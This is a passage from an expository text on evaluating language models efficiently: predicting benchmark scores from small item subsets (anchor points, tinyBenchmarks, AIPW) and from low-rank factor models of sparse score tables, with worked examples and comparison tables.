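High reliability on one set of models does not show that a result holds for others. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gave 25 models a questionnaire about their own behaviour, and the questionnaire's scales had reliabilities above 0.9. The paper notes that its results were stable over repeated runs for those 25 models, and that whether the same scales would emerge from a new sample of models is a separate question. Mandujano Reyes's method has the same limit because it treats each model as a fixed object of interest, so it supports conclusions only about the models in the table.

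How much the similarity between models matters depends on the claim. It helps us predict how the next model from one of the same developers will behave, because that model will probably resemble the ones we have tested. For a claim about what causes a weakness, a replication is useful if it changes the suspected cause. McCoy and colleagues found that four very different designs all failed on sentences with swapped subjects and objects, which is good evidence that no single design caused the failure. But all four had learned from the same training examples, so testing a fifth design trained on those examples would have added little. Retraining one of the four on different examples could have shown whether the data were responsible.

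## Predicting scores from fewer items or fewer benchmarks

Running one large language model on HELM, Stanford's collection of benchmarks, takes more than 4,000 hours of GPU time, or over $10,000 in fees for a paid model, according to *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024). If models' results on different items are correlated, a few items should be enough to predict a new model's results on the rest. This works only if new models follow the same patterns as old ones, so attempts at prediction also test how well the correlation holds for new models.

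### Choosing anchor points

Vivek and colleagues used the item correlations they found in GLUE to pick small sets of representative items. Their method starts from source models, which have already answered the whole benchmark, and has four steps:

1. Convert each source model's confidence on each item to a logit.
2. Correlate every pair of items across the source models. The distance between two items is one minus their correlation, so it runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for exact opposites.
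3. Choose a fixed number of items as anchor points, so that the total distance from all items to their nearest anchor is as small as possible. This is called k-medoids clustering, and it puts every item in a group with one anchor.
4. Run the new model on the anchors alone and average its confidence on them, weighting each anchor by the size of its group.

With $N$ items in the benchmark, $N_g$ of them in group $g$, and a confidence of $p_g$ on that group's anchor, the score is

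$$\sum_g \frac{N_g}{N}\, p_g$$

We can apply the method to the invented response table from the first section, which has four models and six items. If we ask for two anchors, it chooses items 2 and 3. Items 1, 4 and 5 correlate with item 2 at above 0.97 and item 6 at 0.66, so item 2 represents five of the six items. Item 3, which has the suspect label, correlates negatively with all the others and represents only itself.

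| Model | Confidence on item 2 (weight 5/6) | Confidence on item 3 (weight 1/6) | Weighted score | Accuracy on all six items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.33 |

The weighted score ranks the models correctly, even though all four get item 2 right and item 3 wrong. Counting correct answers on these two items would have tied them. But the score isn't an estimate of accuracy, as model D shows, and it requires probabilities that many closed models don't return.

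A second version, the anchor point predictor, estimates results on the other items. For each one, it fits a line through the source models' confidences on the item and its anchor, then uses the line to predict a new model's confidence on the item.

To test the method, Vivek and colleagues drew ten of their 87 combinations of model and prompt as sources, ranked the other 77, and repeated this 100 times. They compared each ranking with the full ranking using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The table shows tau averaged over sets of 1 to 30 items.

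| Task | Random items | Anchor points, weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| QQP | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| RTE | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| QNLI | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| MRPC | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| MNLI | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.61 |

A tau of 0.61 means that about 81% of pairs are in the right order, compared with 76% for random items. Averaging the models' confidence on random items did no better than counting their correct answers, so the gain comes from choosing and weighting the items. Using a general-purpose sentence encoder to choose items that cover the range of meanings in the text did much worse than choosing at random, with an average tau of 0.33.

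The advantage of anchor points over random sentences is largest for the smallest sets. Three anchor points from SST-2 identified the better of two randomly chosen models 84% of the time, compared with 67% for three random sentences.

This test was fairly easy because the 87 rows include models whose fine-tuning had probably failed, and because the same model could be a source with one prompt and a target with another. A harder test used ten open models as sources to rank 15 combinations of OpenAI model and prompt. The average tau was 0.57 with anchor points and 0.50 with random items.

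Random items also catch up as the sets grow. Vivek and colleagues compared the two approaches in 30 settings with different tasks and groups of models. In 19 of them, random items matched the anchor points before the sets reached 100 items, and in five of those they later did better. The weighted score can only rank models so well because it averages confidence, and even over a whole dataset, average confidence doesn't rank models exactly as accuracy does.

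Predicting individual answers is harder than ranking. With ten anchors and ten source models, the predicted label matched the new model's actual label on 80% of items on average. The standard deviation between models was 12 to 20 percentage points, depending on the task, so the predictions were poor for some models. A simpler method, which copies the answers of the source model that behaves most like the new one on ten random items, matched on 79% of items. With 50 source models, the simpler method matched on 84% and the anchors on 82%. On SST-2, predictions for one small group of unusual sentences stayed poor regardless of the number of anchors.

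### Estimating accuracy instead of rank

Maia Polo and colleagues wanted to estimate the score itself on benchmarks where only correctness is available. In one version of their method, they group items that the same models get right and choose the item nearest the centre of each group. In another, they first fit an item response model that gives each language model several abilities. They then group items by difficulty and the abilities they require, because these should be more stable than patterns of right and wrong answers.

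The fitted theory can also fill in the items that a new model hasn't answered. Its $n$ answers provide an estimate of its abilities, and these imply a probability of success on each of the other items. If $\bar y$ is the model's accuracy on the items it answered and $\bar p$ is the average predicted probability on the rest, the estimated accuracy is

$$\frac{n}{N}\,\bar y + \left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\bar p$$

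With 100 of MMLU's 14,000 questions, the second term has a weight of over 99%, so the estimate is only as good as the theory. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore average it with the plain score on the chosen items. The plain score gets a weight of

$$\lambda = \frac{b^2}{\sigma^2/n + b^2}$$

where $b$ is the theory's typical error and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single answer. If $b$ is 3 percentage points and $\sigma^2$ is 0.2, the plain score from 100 random items has a weight of 0.31, and the score from 1,000 has a weight of 0.82.

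In tests on four benchmarks with up to 395 models, the average error was about two percentage points when using 100 items per dataset. For a model that is 60% accurate, 100 random items would give an average error of about 3.9 points, and reducing that to two points would take nearly 400 items.

The errors stayed at about two points when the sources were older models and the targets were newer ones. For 40 models specialised in fields such as biology, finance or programming, the estimates based on patterns of right and wrong answers got worse, while those based on item response theory changed little. Maia Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for a model that fails easy questions and passes hard ones, or that is far more capable than its predecessors. They recommend choosing new items from time to time, using results from more recent models.

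### How far apart two models must be

A small test set that orders models well on average can still misorder closely matched models, the comparisons people care about most, because most pairs in a large collection are far apart and easy to order. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, therefore sorted pairs of models by the gap between their scores on the full benchmark. For each small test set, they found the smallest gap at which it orders at least 80% of pairs the same way as the full benchmark.

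The study used several hundred models from public leaderboards, with 300 as source models in the main results. With ten items, anchor points did best, but two models had to differ by at least 3 points on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro and 6 on BIG-Bench Hard to be ranked reliably. On MMLU, the required gap was 12.5 points with the *tinyBenchmarks* method and 20 with random items.

Larger sets of items can separate models with closer scores. On BIG-Bench Hard, the gap needed to tell models apart in *tinyBenchmarks* fell from 16 points with 10 items to 4 with 100 and 1 with 1,000. But by about 250 items, random sampling was competitive with the other methods on all three benchmarks.

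Anchor points were the worst method at 1,000 items. Yauney and colleagues suspect that the groups had become too uneven in size. On MMLU-Pro, 47% of the 1,000 anchors represented only themselves, while the 100 largest groups contained half of all the items, so half of the score depended on 100 anchors.

Models of the same size often score too close together for these reduced item sets to rank them. Among 32 instruction-tuned models with eight billion parameters, 51% of pairs differed by five points or less on MMLU-Pro, and no method could reliably rank models that close with 25 items. With 1,000 items, most methods could separate models two points apart, but 21% of the pairs were closer than that.

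Ordering 80% of pairs correctly is also a lenient standard, since guessing gets 50%. With random items, meeting it requires a gap of about 0.84 standard errors of the difference, while a significance test with 80% power, the standard in the previous section, requires 2.8.

The best model in a large group is easier to identify than this suggests, because it's usually well ahead of most others. With 25 items from MMLU-Pro, the gap was large enough in about two thirds of the top model's comparisons within the eight-billion-parameter group, but in only one third of the comparisons for a model in the middle of the ranking.

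### Models better than their predecessors

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, including five GLUE tasks for which they used the data from the anchor point study. Each method could use the source models' complete results but only 50 of a target model's answers. In one test, they divided the models into sources and targets at random. In the other, the weakest half were the sources and the strongest 30% were the targets, as when a developer tests a new model that improves on earlier ones.

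| Method, with 50 items | Average error, random split | Average error, stronger targets |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on random items | 4.8 points | 4.6 points |
| Regression on random items | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random sets | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Anchor points, weighted score | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Anchor points, predictor | 3.6 | 13.4 |
| *tinyBenchmarks*, combined estimate | 3.3 | 4.7 |
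| Random items with a correction (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The anchor point results aren't quite a fair test of the original method, because Zhang and colleagues used right and wrong answers instead of confidence, and the weighted score was meant for ranking.

On the random split, careful selection of items added little. Regression, which learns from the source models how to turn 50 results into an overall score, had nearly the lowest error even with randomly chosen items. On stronger models, the same method had about three times the error of counting correct answers.

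As a simplified example, suppose the source models' true accuracies average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A score on 50 random items has a standard error of about 7 points, so most of the variation in these scores comes from which items were drawn. The best prediction of a similar model's true accuracy is therefore its score moved two thirds of the way towards 50%. This reduces the typical error from 7 points to 4. But if a new model's true accuracy is 80%, the same rule predicts 60% on average, which is 20 points too low.

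The method in the last row of the table, augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), mostly avoids this problem. For each new model, it learns from the 50 answers how that model's results relate to the source models' results on the same items. It then predicts the new model's results on every item in the benchmark. With $\bar y$ for the accuracy on the $n$ sampled items, and $\hat y_{\text{in}}$ and $\hat y_{\text{out}}$ for the average predictions on the sampled items and on the others, the estimate is

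$$\bar y + \left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\left(\hat y_{\text{out}} - \hat y_{\text{in}}\right)$$

Suppose a model gets 60% of the 50 items right, and the predictions average 0.62 on those items and 0.55 on the rest of a large benchmark. The sample was probably easier than the benchmark, so the estimate drops by the 7-point difference, to about 53%. An error that makes every prediction 20 points too low cancels in the subtraction. If the predictions are useless, the correction is close to zero on average, which leaves the plain score.

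AIPW beat random sampling on 18 of the 19 benchmarks when the targets were stronger models, but its average advantage was only 13% with 50 items and 2% with 200.

Zhang and colleagues also state that random sampling with twice as many items beats every other method, even on the random split. Their averages support this for stronger models, where 100 random items gave an error of 3.1 points and AIPW with 50 gave 4.0. But on the random split, regression on 50 items had a lower error than 100 random items, at 2.9 points compared with 3.3.

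The gains also depend on how correlated the models' errors are. Zhang and colleagues measured each new model's average error consistency with the source models. Nearly every method except plain random sampling tended to predict scores less accurately for models with lower consistency. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 images was more accurate on average than random sampling with 100, but less accurate for the models least consistent with the sources.

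### From items to whole benchmarks

Whole benchmarks can be redundant too. In *SimBA*, Subramani, Gomez and Diab report that one of HELM's 17 datasets, or one of MMLU's 58, is enough to preserve the ranking of models on the full collection.

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) compiled a table of published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. The models ranged from small ones with a billion parameters to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Only 23% of the cells had a score, because developers rarely run the same tests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of the known scores and tried to recover them by describing the table with one, two or more factors. A factor is a pattern across benchmarks, like the patterns across items in the GLUE tables. Two factors predicted the hidden scores best.

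They also looked at smaller tables in which every model had a score on every benchmark. A table with few rows or columns can contain only a few factors, so the largest two must explain at least a certain share of the variation whatever the data. The last column below gives this minimum, which depends only on the table's size.

| Benchmarks | Models | Explained by one factor | Explained by two | Least that two could explain |
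|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90% | 98% | 50% |
| 7 | 11 | 78% | 91% | 29% |
| 10 | 7 | 87% | 95% | 33% |
| 13 | 6 | 90% | 96% | 40% |

The results are well above the minimum, but they come from very small tables. They also support one dominant factor more strongly than two, since the second adds only 6 to 13 percentage points.

To fill in missing scores, Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a predictor called BenchPress. It converts percentage scores to logits, puts all benchmarks on a common scale, and predicts the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

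$$a_m + c_b + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}$$

where $a_m$ is the model's overall level, $c_b$ is the benchmark's, and the last two terms are the factors. The predictor therefore uses three numbers for each model. With half of each model's scores hidden, its median error was 4.6 points, meaning that half of the predictions were further off than that. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, the completed table had them in the right order 92% of the time. Over all pairs, the figure was 84%.

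GPT-5.5 did about as well when Zeng and Papailiopoulos asked it to predict the same scores from those of five similar models, with the names removed. Its median error was 4.7 points, which fell to 3.5 when the names were included, perhaps because GPT-5.5 had memorized some published results.

BenchPress's median error on the whole table fell to 3.9 points when it was given scores on five well-chosen benchmarks. The five were GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro, the Codeforces programming contests and the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles. But Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose them using the same scores they then predicted, and counted the five known scores as predictions with no error.

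A stricter test on 27 newer models used only models released earlier as sources. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Here too, known scores counted as errors of zero, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. If a model has 25 scores and ten are known, 40% of its errors are automatically zero, and only about a sixth of the real predictions have errors below the overall median.

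### What two factors say about abilities

The first factor looks like general capability. All 133 benchmarks contribute to it in the same direction, and it ranks models in much the same order as their average scores do. The second factor contrasts long-context and coding tests with competition mathematics and web search, and it ranks Claude 3.5 Sonnet above GPT-5.5, a much stronger model.

Predicting scores from two factors doesn't mean that language models have only two abilities. The same predictions could come from one factor for general capability and another for the difference between coding and mathematics, or from one factor for each subject. We can't tell from the data which description is closer to how models work.

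A strong general factor also does not mean that one skill underlies all the tests. If developers train each new model on more poetry and more arithmetic, scores on both will rise together, even if the two skills have nothing in common. The wide range of models in the table strengthens such correlations, as it did in GLUE.

The number of factors also depends on how much data there is. A typical model in the table has about 31 scores, and only half were available in the main prediction test. A third factor could be real but fail to improve predictions because it is too hard to estimate from about 15 scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite one earlier study that found three factors across 27 HELM tasks, and another that found a single factor explained 85% of the variation across 12 benchmarks.

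A small number of factors can also miss the ability a particular benchmark is meant to measure. If a model is good at everything except one kind of task, the factors will predict a good score on that task too, and only running the test will reveal the weakness. Zeng and Papailiopoulos similarly say that being predictable doesn't make a benchmark unnecessary.

Their predictions were less accurate for benchmarks that had few known scores, a wide spread of scores, or no closely correlated benchmark. They were also less accurate for models that were weaker, lacked a reasoning mode, had few known scores, or were unlike any other model in the table. Using recent models as sources improved predictions for new models. When predicting a model's scores, removing all other models from the same developer had no clear effect, which fits the results from Kohli's panel.

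Inconsistency in the published scores also limits how accurately they can be predicted. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that changing only the testing software can move a score by more than five points, which is more than BenchPress's median error.

### When models answer different questions

Most of these methods need models that answered the same items, or at least a table of overall scores. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, use the text of the answers instead. They convert questions and answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and treat two models as similar if they gave similar answers to similar questions. To predict a new model's score on a task, they average the scores of the five most similar models. They exclude every model from the new model's developer, so that closely related models can't make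 the prediction easier.

The table shows the average errors for 93 models on 18 tasks from Stanford's HELM, when each model answered its own random questions.

| Method | One question per task | Eight questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the questions answered | 29.2 points | 9.2 points |
| Similar models, comparing only shared questions | 17.1 | 11.1 |
| Similar models, comparing similar questions | 13.7 | 10.9 |
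| Combination of the first and third | 12.6 | 7.3 |

The score from a single question is easy to beat, since on many tasks it can only be 0% or 100%. The method in the second row is a more informative comparison. It had little information about which models were alike, because two models rarely answered the same question. Yet with one question per task, it achieved more than three quarters of the third method's improvement over the plain score. Much of the improvement probably comes from knowing how models in general score on each task. By eight questions per task, the new model's own answers predicted its scores better than its resemblance to other models did, though combining the two worked better still.

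Helm and colleagues also predicted scores on tasks that a model hadn't attempted, and compared their method with the low-rank approach of Zeng and Papailiopoulos. With half of the scores missing, the low-rank approach had an average error of 10.5 points on HELM and 9.6 on a second collection of 16 tasks. These figures aren't directly comparable with the median of 4.6 points for BenchPress, because a few large errors raise an average more than a median, and the benchmarks differed. Combining the two approaches reduced the error to 6.9 points on the second collection, but only to 10.0 on HELM, where the improvement varied too much across tasks to be statistically significant.
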